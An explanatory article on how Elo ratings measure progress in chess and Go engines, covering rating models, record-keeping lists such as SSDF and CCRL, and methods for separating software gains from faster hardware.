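# Rating trends and jumps in game-playing AI: how to tell whether a new method broke the trend

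## What a rating measures and how game programs work

Programs that play board games, called engines, have competed against one another for decades. Their results form a long record of performance on one kind of scale, the Elo rating, and such records are rare in artificial intelligence. An Elo rating is a number assigned to a player so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. Human chess players have Elo ratings too.

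The records for chess and Go look very different. In chess, the Swedish Chess Computer Association plays engines against one another and publishes a rating list. For *Historic trends in chess AI*, AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI progress, tracked the rating of the top engine on that list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The group found a steady climb, with no jump worth ten years of extra progress. The most notable jump, worth four years, came in 2008, at about the same time as the association began using faster computers.

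The ratings of top Go programs seem to have jumped by more than 3,200 points in about two years. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced DeepMind's program AlphaGo, gives a rating of 1,929 for Crazy Stone, one of the strongest commercial Go programs of 2015. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) later gave that version a rating of 3,144 and its successors ratings of 3,739, 4,858 and 5,185, all by 2017.

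A jump in ratings may be an artefact rather than a real leap, and one possible cause is more powerful hardware. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs against Fan Hui. The earlier trend may also have been steeper than it looks. Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* points out that deep learning was already improving Go programs before AlphaGo, which makes the gap between AlphaGo and the trend slightly smaller but doesn't eliminate it. The highest ratings also rely on games between versions of AlphaGo, because no other program was strong enough to compete with them. Judging these explanations requires knowing what a rating point measures.

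### What a rating difference predicts

Let d be one player's rating minus the opponent's. Then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where the expected score is the average number of points per game, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss.

| Rating difference d | Expected score of the higher-rated player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 230 | 0.79 |
| 400 | 0.91 |

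Every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten, so the odds are ten to one at 400 points and a hundred to one at 800 (HermanHiddema, 2017, in the forum thread *How strong is Alphago (blitz mode) ?*). This calculation assumes that strength can be measured on a single scale, so it fails if A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating on a list changes no prediction. Jones (2021) makes this point in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* before choosing his own zero. To fix the scale, a rating list needs an anchor, which is a player or value held constant. DeepMind anchored the first AlphaGo ratings to Fan Hui, at 2,908.

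A rating doesn't measure how close a program is to perfect play. A program rated 3,000 is not twice as good as one rated 1,500, and no point on the scale marks perfect play. Jones could mark that point only because he studied Hex, a game in which two players race to connect their own sides of the board, and used small boards. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to nine by nine, so he set perfect play to zero and gave weaker players negative ratings. No one has a perfect program for chess or full-size Go.

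The number of rating points available depends on the game, so a rating is not an amount of intelligence. In Jones's experiments, the rating gap between random and perfect play grew by hundreds of points with each step in board size, although the rules stayed the same.

The size of a rating gap also depends on how often games are drawn. In 2017, AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, played 100 games against the chess engine Stockfish. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none, which is a score of 0.64, or a gap of only 100 points. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) note in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that frequent draws in high-level chess tend to compress the rating scale compared with shogi or Go. A 100-point gap in chess is therefore not the same achievement as a 100-point gap in Go.

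The rating formula printed in DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero papers doesn't match the win rates DeepMind quotes. Both papers write the formula with exp, meaning powers of e (about 2.718), and a constant of 1/400. Under that formula, a player with a 230-point lead should win 64% of the time. But the AlphaGo paper equates 230 points with 79%, which is the base-10 result. The AlphaGo Zero paper equates 200 points with 75%, which is closer to the base-10 result of 76% than to the base-e result of 62%.

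Match results also suggest that the ratings use base 10. AlphaGo Zero, rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master, beat it by 89 games to 11. The base-10 formula predicts 87 wins in 100, and the base-e formula predicts 69. This is only a rough check, because the match allowed far more thinking time than the rating games. The ratings are ordinary base-10 Elo ratings, and the printed formula seems to contain a notation error, since with exp the constant should be about 1/174. A reader who took the formula literally would shrink every rating gap to less than half its real size.

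### How a program chooses a move

The classic chess engine combines tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies, with an evaluation function, which scores a position without looking any further. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. The search assumes that each side will pick its best option, so a move is worth only as much as the position left after the opponent's strongest reply. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80, so the engine cannot follow every line to the end. Instead, it stops at some depth and uses the evaluation function to score the positions it has reached. It also saves work through alpha-beta pruning: once one reply shows a move to be worse than an alternative already found, the engine skips the other replies to that move.

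In the version of Stockfish that AlphaZero faced, the evaluation function was a weighted sum of features that people had chosen, such as the value of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second. The same program plays better on a faster computer because it examines more positions in the same time.

This design worked poorly for Go, where a position offers about 250 moves and nobody managed to write a good enough evaluation function. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, got around the problem by running many simulations from the current position. In each simulation, the program favors moves that have done well so far, with a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. At the edge of the explored tree, it estimates who will win, originally by finishing the game with quick, partly random moves (a "rollout"). It then uses the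 result to update the average for each move along the path. When time runs out, AlphaGo's version plays the most visited move. Go programs of this kind reached strong amateur level and then, by Plaat's account, stagnated there for years.

AlphaGo kept the Monte Carlo search and added two neural networks. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, so that the search spends its time on plausible moves. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million positions from human games on KGS, an online Go server, and it matched the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier work. The value network serves as an evaluation function by estimating who will win. One pass through it came close to the accuracy of rollouts played by a strong policy network, using 15,000 times less computation. Silver and colleagues also tested a policy network, improved by further training, without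 any search. It won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

Self-play training trains a program on games against copies or earlier versions of itself. AlphaGo Zero learned only from self-play, starting with the rules and a single network with random weights that served as both policy and value network. For every move it ran a search of 1,600 simulations, which usually found a better move than the network alone would have chosen. The network was then trained to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game, and the improved network guided the next round of searches. The program played 4.9 million games in three days. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, write that each round improves the program slightly and also raises the quality of the next round's games.

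Such a program can play against its own earlier versions. A rating computed only from games between these versions is called a self-play rating. It does not show how well the program would do against other opponents.

The engines that matter most for the question of jumps are these:

| Program | Game | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Rybka | Chess | Classic search engine; version 3 led the Swedish list in 2008 |
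| Stockfish | Chess | Open-source engine, winner of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship |
| Leela Chess Zero | Chess | Open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's method |
| Crazy Stone | Go | Commercial program with Monte Carlo tree search |
| AlphaGo Fan | Go | Beat Fan Hui in October 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Go | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | Go | Beat leading professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 |
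| AlphaGo Zero | Go | Learned by self-play alone, 2017 |
| AlphaZero | Chess, shogi, Go | General version of AlphaGo Zero, 2017 |

### Go ranks and stones

Go players had their own scale long before Elo ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) describes how beginners start around 30 kyu and count down towards 1 kyu. Amateur dan grades then count up to about 7 dan, and professionals have separate dan grades, up to 9. The scale is based on handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player may place on the board before the game starts. By the usual rule of thumb, one amateur grade equals one stone. For professionals, computer-go.info assumes a grade is only about a third of a stone. It also assumes that a stone means the same at every level of play, which makes graphs easier to draw but is far from certain.

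On the AlphaGo scale, one amateur dan grade on KGS is roughly 230 Elo points, so 230 points can serve as the value of a handicap stone. The handicap games allow a rough test of that figure. AlphaGo on a single machine was rated 2,890, which is 961 points above Crazy Stone. When DeepMind gave Crazy Stone four handicap stones, AlphaGo still won 77% of the games, the score that a 210-point lead predicts, so the stones had closed the gap by about 750 points. Under the rules DeepMind used, four stones amounted to three free moves, which makes each free move worth about 250 points. That is close to 230, but the 961-point gap is itself imprecise. AlphaGo lost only one of 495 even games against other programs, and it is hard to estimate the size of a gap from such lopsided results.

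### Trend, jump and slope change

"Leap" needs a definition as well. Suppose the best engine in some game gains 50 points a year and reaches 2,150 in year 3. That yearly rate is the trend. A new method then appears, and the record can go on in several ways:

| Year | Trend continues | Jump | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,150 | 2,150 | 2,150 |
| 4 | 2,200 | 2,500 | 2,250 |
| 5 | 2,250 | 2,550 | 2,350 |
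| 6 | 2,300 | 2,600 | 2,450 |
| 9 | 2,450 | 2,750 | 2,750 |

A jump, or discontinuity, is a gain above what the trend predicts, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. In the jump column, the record rises by 350 points in one year. That would have taken seven years at the old rate, and one year's gain was expected anyway, so the jump is six years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures jumps this way across technologies from bridges to explosives. It counts only jumps of at least ten years, and calls those of at least a hundred years large, so the invented engine's jump would not count. The investigators also judge separately whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out, because even a jump of many years means little if the earlier trend was irregular.

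A slope change is a lasting change in the yearly rate. In the last column, the engine gains 100 points a year from year 4 onwards, and no single year stands out. Real technologies show both patterns, sometimes together. AI Impacts found that in 1987 one material raised the record temperature for superconductivity by 140 years' worth of progress, and that the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before.

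By year 9, the engine reaches 2,750 points with either the jump or the slope change. A researcher with ratings only for years 3 and 9 could not tell which had happened, and the two forecasts for year 12 would differ by 150 points.

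## Computing ratings and keeping them comparable over decades

Distinguishing a jump from a change in slope requires a rating for every year, all on one scale. Several groups of volunteers keep such records for chess. How much progress a record shows depends partly on how the volunteers compute the ratings and how they place new engines on the same scale as old ones.

### Fitting all the games at once

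Human ratings need constant updating because people improve and decline. The strength of a given engine version on a given computer doesn't change, so testers can pool all its games, whatever their date, and find the set of ratings that best fits the results.

The usual tool for computing ratings is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a positive strength. The chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. If a rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, this rule for the chance of winning is exactly the Elo formula. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model's history.

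Fitting the model means finding the ratings that make the actual results most likely. If a draw counts as half a win, the best-fitting ratings make each engine's expected points over all its games equal the points it scored.

Suppose A scores 64 out of 100 against B, B scores 64 out of 100 against C, and A scores 70 out of 100 against C. The first two results each suggest a gap of 100 rating points, which would put A 200 above C, but the third suggests a gap of only 147. The best fit puts A 83 rating points above B and B 83 above C. It predicts that A will score 62 against B and 72 against C, which is slightly off for each match but matches A's combined score of 134. Every rating in a pool depends on every game in it, so a new match can shift the rating of an engine that last played years ago.

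EloStat, an older program, treated each engine as if it had played all its games against one opponent of average strength. Coulom's *Bayesian Elo Rating* gives a case where this fails badly. If A beats B, B draws with C, and C beats D, EloStat rates B 218 points above C, although their only game was a draw.

Rémi Coulom's BayesElo and Miguel Ballicora's Ordo avoid this mistake. In *ORDO*, Ballicora (2015) stresses that his program computes ratings from all results together. According to *Exact Ratings for Everyone on Lichess*, Ordo starts with a guess for every rating and improves the guesses until they settle.

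### Why BayesElo and Ordo report different gains

Ordo uses only the score. BayesElo estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately, with one parameter for the advantage of moving first (about 33 points for White) and another for how common draws are. With the default settings, and ignoring the first-move advantage, an engine must be rated 97 points above its opponent to win half its games outright. Two equal engines would each win 36% of their games and draw 27%. Coulom fitted these defaults to 29,610 games from one series of engine tournaments.

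In this model, a draw counts as much as a win plus a loss. In the forum thread *EloStat, Bayeselo and Ordo*, the chess programmer H. G. Muller explained that 60 wins, 30 draws and 10 losses therefore count as 90 wins and 40 losses, or 69% instead of 75%. The draw parameter makes up for this as long as draws are about as common as the default assumes. When they are more common, BayesElo reports a smaller rating gap than the Elo formula would.

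A forum member tested BayesElo on 1,000 games in which one engine scored 76% and 48% of the games were draws. BayesElo reported a gap of 158 points, whereas the Elo formula gives 200. With 10,000 games in the same proportions it reported 160, so more games don't close the difference. Kaufman (2021), in *BayesianElo or Ordo ?*, concluded from these results that BayesElo doesn't shrink the gap when there are no draws, but shrinks it by up to about 20% when the weaker engine never wins. A new engine could therefore gain 200 points on one list and 160 on another from identical games.

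BayesElo also starts from the assumption that engines are close in strength, and only many games can outweigh that assumption. It puts the winner 82 points ahead after a single win and 338 points ahead after ten wins out of ten. The assumption has little effect on a large list. Adam Hair, a tester for CCRL, one of the main chess lists, tested this in the thread *Advantage for White; Bayeselo (to Rémi Coulom)*. Weakening the assumption widened the gap between the list's best and worst engines from 1,392 points to 1,400. Replacing the default draw parameter with one fitted to CCRL's own games widened it to 1,498.

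Muller defended the treatment of draws because it matched data from computer games, and argued that ignoring it exaggerates the distance between top and bottom. One CCRL tester said that Ordo could just as well be accused of stretching ratings. Both points are fair, but Kaufman's point that draws become more frequent as engines get stronger matters more for measuring jumps, because it means the contraction is uneven. This makes recent gains look smaller than old ones, whereas an even contraction would shrink a jump and the earlier trend by the same factor, leaving the jump worth the same number of years. In 2021 Kaufman suspected, in the thread *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021*, that BayesElo might be cutting the gains of the newest versions in half. He put a question mark after that figure, and his own estimate three days later was the 20%.

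### How many games a small gain needs

Even if the rating model is perfect, chance affects the measured rating difference between two engines. Suppose two nearly equal engines play 1,000 games, with 60% draws and 20% wins for each side. The average score is 0.5, which is also the score for a draw, while a win or loss differs from it by half a point. The variance per game is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, so the standard deviation is 0.316. Dividing by the square root of 1,000 gives a standard error of 0.01 for the average score. Near an even score, one Elo point changes the expected score by 0.00144, so the standard error is 0.01 / 0.00144, or about 7 Elo points, and the 95% range is about 14 points either way.

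| Games (60% draws) | Standard error in Elo points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 | ±43 |
| 1,000 | 7 | ±14 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | ±4 |
| 100,000 | 0.7 | ±1.4 |

A measured gain of 5 rating points over 1,000 games is weak evidence that a new version is stronger. A 5-point gain needs about 7,400 games before its 95% range excludes zero, and a 2-point gain needs about 46,000. If the old and new versions each play 1,000 games against other engines instead of each other, both ratings are uncertain, and the 95% range for the gain widens to about 19 points either way.

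Draws narrow these ranges. Without draws, the range after 1,000 games would be 22 points either way. Coulom noted that in BayesElo, a draw moves two ratings closer together and also makes both estimates more precise.

Ratings for new entries at the top of a list need particular caution. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) introduced a leader at 3,610 after only 297 games, and its compilers warned that more games were needed. Under the assumptions above, a rating based on 297 games is uncertain by about 25 points either way. The top rating on any list is also probably inflated by some luck, because it is the highest of several uncertain ratings. These errors are too small to account for a jump of several hundred points, but they can easily create or hide a difference equal to a year's progress in a record that rises by about 50 points a year.

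### Draws, openings, thinking time and opponents

More games cannot remove an error that comes from the test conditions. The draw rate matters even when the program computing the ratings handles it well. Suppose the better engine wins three out of every four decisive games:

| Share of games drawn | Better engine's score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 191 |
| 60% | 60% | 70 |
| 80% | 55% | 35 |

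In Hair's analysis of CCRL's faster games, the fitted draw rate rose from about 19% at an average rating of 2,000 to 36% at 3,000. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) warns that systems which ignore this pattern may produce unreliable ratings. Vega Chess, the maker of a tournament program, explains that a single draw parameter gives two masters the same chance of a draw as two beginners. But letting the parameter vary with strength can make the fitting unstable, with several competing solutions.

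Draws may put a ceiling on chess ratings. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan imagines an engine strong enough to draw a fixed share of its games against any opponent. If that share is half, the engine scores at least 25%, so no opponent could be rated more than 191 points above it. Regan thinks the ceiling may be close in chess but higher in Go, where the margin between a win and a loss is very small. A slowdown at the top of a chess list may therefore come from the game rather than a shortage of new ideas.

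Openings also affect the rating gap between engines. An engine can play its first moves from an opening book, a stored collection of good lines, and a well-prepared book can win games before the engine starts calculating. Graham Banks of CCRL wrote in *Question to all testers* that the group tries to measure engines without the influence of their own books. But testers who use a shared book still have to choose one. One contributor to *Creating a new (and independent) rating list* had seen anecdotes of one engine doing better than another with a particular book, and worried that some groups let each tester pick the book. Quiet, balanced openings also tend to produce more draws and therefore smaller rating gaps.

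More thinking time usually has the same effect, because both sides make fewer mistakes. CCRL keeps separate lists for fast and slow games, and the same engines have different ratings on each. In *Real engine ELO* (2026), John Kominek argued that both lists are right. They are separate rating pools, and fast play magnifies the differences between engines. A gain measured at a few minutes per game therefore can't be compared directly with one measured at tournament speed.

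The choice of opponents also affects ratings. Kaufman tested engines ranging from a rating of about 2,000 to the strongest of 2021 against Leela Chess Zero. The rating gaps between them were only about two thirds as large as on the usual lists. He concluded that progress was real but overstated.

### Who keeps the records

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has the longest record. Its forerunner began in 1979 alongside the magazine *PLY*, which printed the first public rating list in 1984. According to *SSDF* (2012), each engine has its own computer and opening book, and two hours for its first 40 moves. These conditions are close to those of serious human chess, and they make testing slow. Even so, ChessBase's *Fritz comes second, just behind Deep Fritz* (2003) reports that by January 2003 the list was based on over 90,000 games by 250 computers, counting each pairing of program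 and machine as one computer.

CCRL (Computer Chess Rating Lists) and CEGT (Chess Engines Grand Tournament) both date from 2005. Both try to keep hardware differences out of their ratings, so that a higher rating means a better program. CCRL's volunteers own different computers, so they adjust the time limit to match each machine's speed. *CCRL 40/15 Testing Conditions (previously 40/40)* (Banks, 2007) defines the standard as 40 moves in 40 minutes on a particular 2.4 GHz Athlon processor. Each tester measures their computer's speed by running Crafty, an old engine, and a machine twice as fast as the reference gets half the time. Banks also advises testers to avoid pairing engines rated about 400 points or more apart, since they learn little from such one-sided matches. CEGT uses similar machines. For one of its lists, *New rating list @ CEGT* (Wolfgang) specifies a few named processors,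 one core per engine, fixed memory and 50 games per match. CCRL has used BayesElo to calculate ratings and CEGT has used Ordo, so their ratings can differ even when the games are similar.

Many readers meet this history through Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024). Its compilers transcribed the numbers for 1985 to 2019 by hand from a Chess.com video that drew mainly on SSDF, and took later numbers directly from SSDF. A copy from July 2026 still ends in 2023. AI Impacts took its SSDF figures from a table on Wikipedia and did not verify them. These graphs all go back to the Swedish SSDF list, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. CCRL and CEGT can provide a check, but only from 2005 onwards.

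### Anchors, drift and new machines

A rating record needs a fixed zero point, which Ordo's default setting does not provide. It sets the average of all engines in the pool to 2,300, so adding an engine can shift the ratings of the others. Suppose a pool holds two engines, rated 2,250 and 2,350, and a new one arrives that is 100 points stronger than the leader. To keep the average at 2,300, the three must be rated 2,200, 2,300 and 2,400. The top rating rises by 50 points instead of 100, and the old engines each lose 50 points although their strength has not changed.

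An anchor prevents this. SCCT (2021), a private list, fixes the engine Shredder 13 at 3,275 and calculates all other ratings relative to it. But an anchor works only while games connect it to newer engines, directly or through other engines. Testers eventually stop using old engines because the results become too lopsided. SSDF's leaders of 1984 and 2016 are 1,735 points apart, and the formula predicts that the older one would score about one point in 22,000 games, which is too rare to check with a match. The record connects the two through a chain of engines, each of which played opponents fairly close to its own strength.

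Random errors add up slowly along such a chain. Ten links with a standard error of 7 points each give a total standard error of about 22 points, which is small next to the total distance of 1,735. A bias that repeats in every link is more serious. If each gap were 10% too large, the total would be nearly 160 points too large.

Record keepers sometimes also move the whole scale. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page, the association lowered its ratings several times between 1985 and 1989, by roughly 180 points in all, and by another 100 in 2000, because the top engines' ratings seemed too high compared with people's. CCRL testers also once took 100 points off their list because the ratings felt too high. Such a shift leaves every gap within a list unchanged, but it distorts a graph made by copying the top rating from each year's list. On such a graph, the 2000 correction would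 look like a loss of nearly two years of progress.

Wikipedia's table probably uses ratings from after the correction of 2000. It gives 2,306 for MChess Pro 5.0, the leader at the end of 1995. Older SSDF lists, which Picado reproduces in *Computer engioes really have advanced*, rated the same program 2,414 on a Pentium 90. The difference of 108 points is close to the size of the correction.

A new test machine creates a different problem, because it makes the engines stronger. SSDF treats an engine on a new computer as a new entry and rates it from its games against older entries. This keeps the scale intact, but the top of the list rises through faster hardware as well as better programming, as it did in 2008. The compilation in Picado's post therefore sorts SSDF ratings by machine. Only two machines, the Pentium 90 and the 1,200 MHz Athlon, had run enough engines for a reasonable comparison.

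### The chess record from 1984 to 2016

The best SSDF rating was 1,631 at the end of 1984. According to *swedish chess computer association* (2017), a copy of Wikipedia's article, it had risen 1,735 points to 3,366 by 2016. The table adds MChess Pro's rating and the leader's rating from the January 2003 list, which is used here for the end of 2002.

| End of year | Best SSDF rating | Average gain per year since the row above |
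|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1,631 | – |
| 1995 | 2,306 | 61 |
| 2002 | 2,755 | 64 |
| 2016 | 3,366 | 44 |

The average gain over the 32 years was 54 points a year. This figure is fairly robust to possible errors in the table's scale. If none of the later corrections had been applied to the 1984 rating, the true gain would be about 280 points larger, and the average would be 63 points a year.

Whether ratings rose steadily is less certain. They rose about a third more slowly after 2002 than before, even though the later period includes the 2008 step. AI Impacts assumed a straight-line trend when it looked for jumps. A researcher who used only the years since 2002 would expect 44 points a year, and would count a jump of 270 points as six years of progress instead of five. More frequent draws could explain part of the slowdown, but how much can't be determined from the yearly leaders' ratings alone.

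### Engines and human ratings

Computer ratings such as 3,366 are only weakly linked to the human scale, on which Magnus Carlsen set the record of 2,882 in 2014. Regan points out that games between computers don't connect to the human pool, and that the notable matches between people and machines under tournament conditions amount to only a few hundred games in 40 years. SSDF's repeated corrections were attempts to repair this link. Once engines were far stronger than people, even new matches would have been too lopsided to help.

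The link can be tested lower down the scale, and it looks doubtful there too. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, Kaufman, a grandmaster, describes playing fast games against an old version of the engine Gaviota. CCRL rated that version 2,535, above the 2,500 that a grandmaster needs, but Kaufman didn't believe it would earn the title against people. This is one player's impression, but a rating gap measured between engines need not be the same size against humans, who make different mistakes.

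Before such matches were possible, researchers tried to project a machine's rating on the human scale from games against itself. Ken Thompson had his machine Belle play copies of itself that searched to different depths, and found a gain of about 200 points for each extra move of look-ahead. A follow-up experiment found smaller gains at greater depth. Around 1990, one team concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. The builders of Deep Thought, the forerunner of IBM's Deep Blue, projected a rating of 3,400. Regan judges that Deep Blue fell between the two forecasts.

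Regan's method rates a player by the quality of their moves, not by their results. The engine Rybka 3 analyses nearly every legal move in each position, and a statistical model then compares the player's choices with Rybka's evaluations. Regan trained the model on thousands of games played by people rated from 1,600 to 2,700, so its output is on the same scale as human ratings. It rates Deep Blue's play in the 1997 match against Garry Kasparov at 2,850, with a 95% range of 190 points either way.

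Regan's method needs far more moves than most matches provide. In 1989 the machine Hitech earned 3,085 in one event and 2,445 in another, each with a margin of about 300 points either way. Regan also warns that the ratings measure similarity to Rybka 3, the engine used to judge the moves, and that they probably lose resolution before 3,100. In the 2015 computer world championship, the winner, Jonny, scored seven points out of eight and got a rating of 2,970, while the next four finishers together got 3,035. The ratings level off near 3,000, which could mean either that progress slowed or that Rybka 3 cannot distinguish stronger engines. They can roughly place machines up to about Deep Blue's time, but they give little help in estimating how far the engines of 2016 had surpassed people.

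## Separating better programs from faster computers

The top rating on the Swedish SSDF list rose 54 points a year between 1984 and 2016, but the computers used for testing also got faster. A new method deserves credit only for the gain that would remain on the same computer. Testers have tried to isolate that gain in three ways.

One way to separate better programs from faster computers is to slow a new engine down to the speed of an old computer. Any advantage it still has over the engines of that time comes from the program. This probably understates progress, since nobody tunes recent engines for slow machines, and it leaves out engines too large to run on an old computer.

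Another way to separate the two effects is to run an old engine on a new computer. The program stays the same, so any gain comes from the hardware. But programmers in 1995 wrote for a single slow processor with little memory, so their engines can't use all the processors and memory of a new machine.

Testers can also run engines of all ages on one machine, or adjust the thinking time to compensate for differences between machines, as CCRL does. This gives a rating for every year on constant hardware. However, the results may depend on which machine the testers choose, and they don't measure how much playing strength came from faster computers.

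Regan cites a match in which a new engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine on hardware fifty times as fast. Ten years of better programming therefore added more strength than 5.6 doublings of speed, but the match was too lopsided to measure how much more.

### Stockfish 8 on a 1994 computer

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) imitated slower machines by limiting the number of positions, or nodes, that Stockfish 8 could search. Stockfish 8 was one of the strongest engines without a neural network. It played 10,000 games against slowed versions of itself and against older engines. Hippke used the older engines to calibrate the ratings, because games between versions of one program would have produced only a self-play rating. Hippke then used old benchmarks to convert node counts into processor speeds, and speeds into years.

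Stockfish 8 was rated about 3,400 at 2019 hardware speeds. When limited to 68 million instructions per second, it was rated 2,850, roughly the same as Garry Kasparov. Intel's 486-DX4, a desktop processor introduced in 1994, runs at 70 million instructions per second. On this estimate, a desktop computer running Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him with 480 special-purpose chess chips. Hippke puts the largest gap between old and new programs at two to three orders of magnitude in computing power, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

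Hippke thinks the estimates of computing power are off by perhaps 20%, and certainly by less than 50%, which hardly matters next to a factor of 100. The comparison with Kasparov is weaker, because it relies on the doubtful link between engine ratings and human ones. Hippke also left the engine's memory unchanged, although a 1994 machine would have had much less, but later judged that memory changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points.

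The gap was smaller on the slowest machines, where no program can do much, and for Leela Chess Zero, which follows AlphaZero's method. Leela reached a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 reached the same rating with half as much computing. A test on old hardware would therefore undervalue Leela's method, which works best on hardware that didn't exist in 1994.

### What a doubling of speed is worth

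To compare a better program with a faster computer, testers need to know how many rating points a doubling of speed adds. This gain shrinks as engines get faster. In a 2021 discussion, Hippke put it at about 300 points at very low speeds, about 70 where engines usually operate, and about 30 after roughly ten doublings from the low end. One contributor to the forum thread *Doubling of time control* guessed that the gain for the engine Komodo would reach zero at a CCRL rating of 3,700 to 3,800, because every game it played against itself would end in a draw.

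The figure of 70 is only a rule of thumb. In the thread *Stockfish 8*, testers estimated that a doubling adds about 90 points in games of a few minutes. The Stockfish project's measurements, reposted in *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023), show that a 1% speed-up adds 2.10 points in games with ten seconds per side plus a small increment, and 1.43 points with sixty seconds. If those rates held over a whole doubling, the gains would be higher still, at 146 and 100 points respectively.

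Any software gain can be expressed in doublings by dividing it by the value of one doubling. Take Stockfish 13, which CCRL rated 379 points above Stockfish 3, a version about eight years older:

| Value of one doubling | Doublings needed for 379 points | Increase in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.3 | 2.4 times |
| 70 | 5.4 | 43 times |
| 30 | 12.6 | 6,400 times |

The same 379 points can therefore equal a trivial speed-up or an enormous one, depending on where on the curve the games are played. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke measured the factor directly by giving Stockfish 3 more time until it matched Stockfish 13. It needed 32 times as much (range 30 to 35). That is five doublings worth about 76 points each, so the rule of thumb works well here.

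### Adapting to bigger computers

Hippke ran that test to answer a question from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Christiano divides progress into faster computers, better software, and software that is better suited to faster computers. Programmers choose methods that work well on the machines they have, so some apparent improvements in software may be adaptations to faster hardware that would have been of little use on earlier machines.

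Christiano proposed two matches to separate software gains from hardware gains. The first runs the old engine on its original hardware and measures how little computing power the new engine needs to beat it. The second runs the new engine on modern hardware and measures how much computing power the old engine needs to win. Suppose the new engine needs only 1% of the old hardware's computing power, while the old engine needs 10,000 times that of the new hardware. Software has then improved by a factor of 100 at the old level of play and 10,000 at the new one. The additional factor of 100 comes from adapting the software to faster hardware.

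The same effect makes it impossible to give software a single share of the credit. Here are some invented ratings:

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old engine | 2,400 | 2,700 |
| New engine | 2,800 | 3,300 |

Moving from the old engine on the old computer to the new engine on the new computer gains 900 points. On the old computer, the new engine is 400 points better than the old one, so software accounts for 44% of the gain. On the new computer, it is 600 points better, so software accounts for 67%. Both calculations are correct. They differ because 200 of the points appear only when the new engine runs on the new computer.

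Christiano also wanted to exclude knowledge that programmers had computed on large machines and stored, such as endgame tables, which list perfect play for positions with few pieces. Endgame tables matter little. According to *Useful data*, a collection of Stockfish test results, six-piece tables added about 15 points to versions 6 to 8 and under 3 points to version 15. Neural networks are a bigger problem, because training them can take far more computing than an old machine could have supplied.

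### Old engines on new computers

Hippke first tried Rebel 6, from a series that was among the strongest between 1980 and 2005. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish. Losing every game gives only a minimum for the rating gap. If Rebel's true draw rate were 0.3%, it would still have a 5% chance of getting no draws in 1,000 games, and that draw rate corresponds to a gap of about 1,130 points.

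The published ratings already put Rebel, running on a 1990s Pentium, 1,129 points behind Stockfish 13. Taken literally, the match result implies that a modern computer made Rebel no stronger, which is hard to believe. The rating lists may understate such a large gap, or the adaptor that connected Rebel to the testing program may have weakened its play.

The two versions of Stockfish were close enough for a useful test. Hippke compared good but affordable processors from 2013 and 2021 and found that the newer one ran Stockfish about eight times as fast. Eight times the computing power closed 189 points of the gap between the versions. That is about 50% of the 379-point gap on the CCRL list and 30% of the 631-point gap in the Stockfish team's own tests of new versions against old ones. Hippke therefore attributed 30–50% of the progress to computing power and 50–70% to software.

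That calculation understates software's share of the gain. CCRL compares engines on equal hardware, so the 379 points come from software alone. Better software and faster computers together gained about 379 + 189 = 568 points, two thirds of which came from software. Counting in doublings gives software nearly the same share, 63%, because software was worth five doublings and hardware three. Hippke tested only fast games of up to about 30 seconds and considered 100 games the minimum for a useful result. A 100-game match leaves an uncertainty of about 40 points either way.

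### Why estimates of software's share differ

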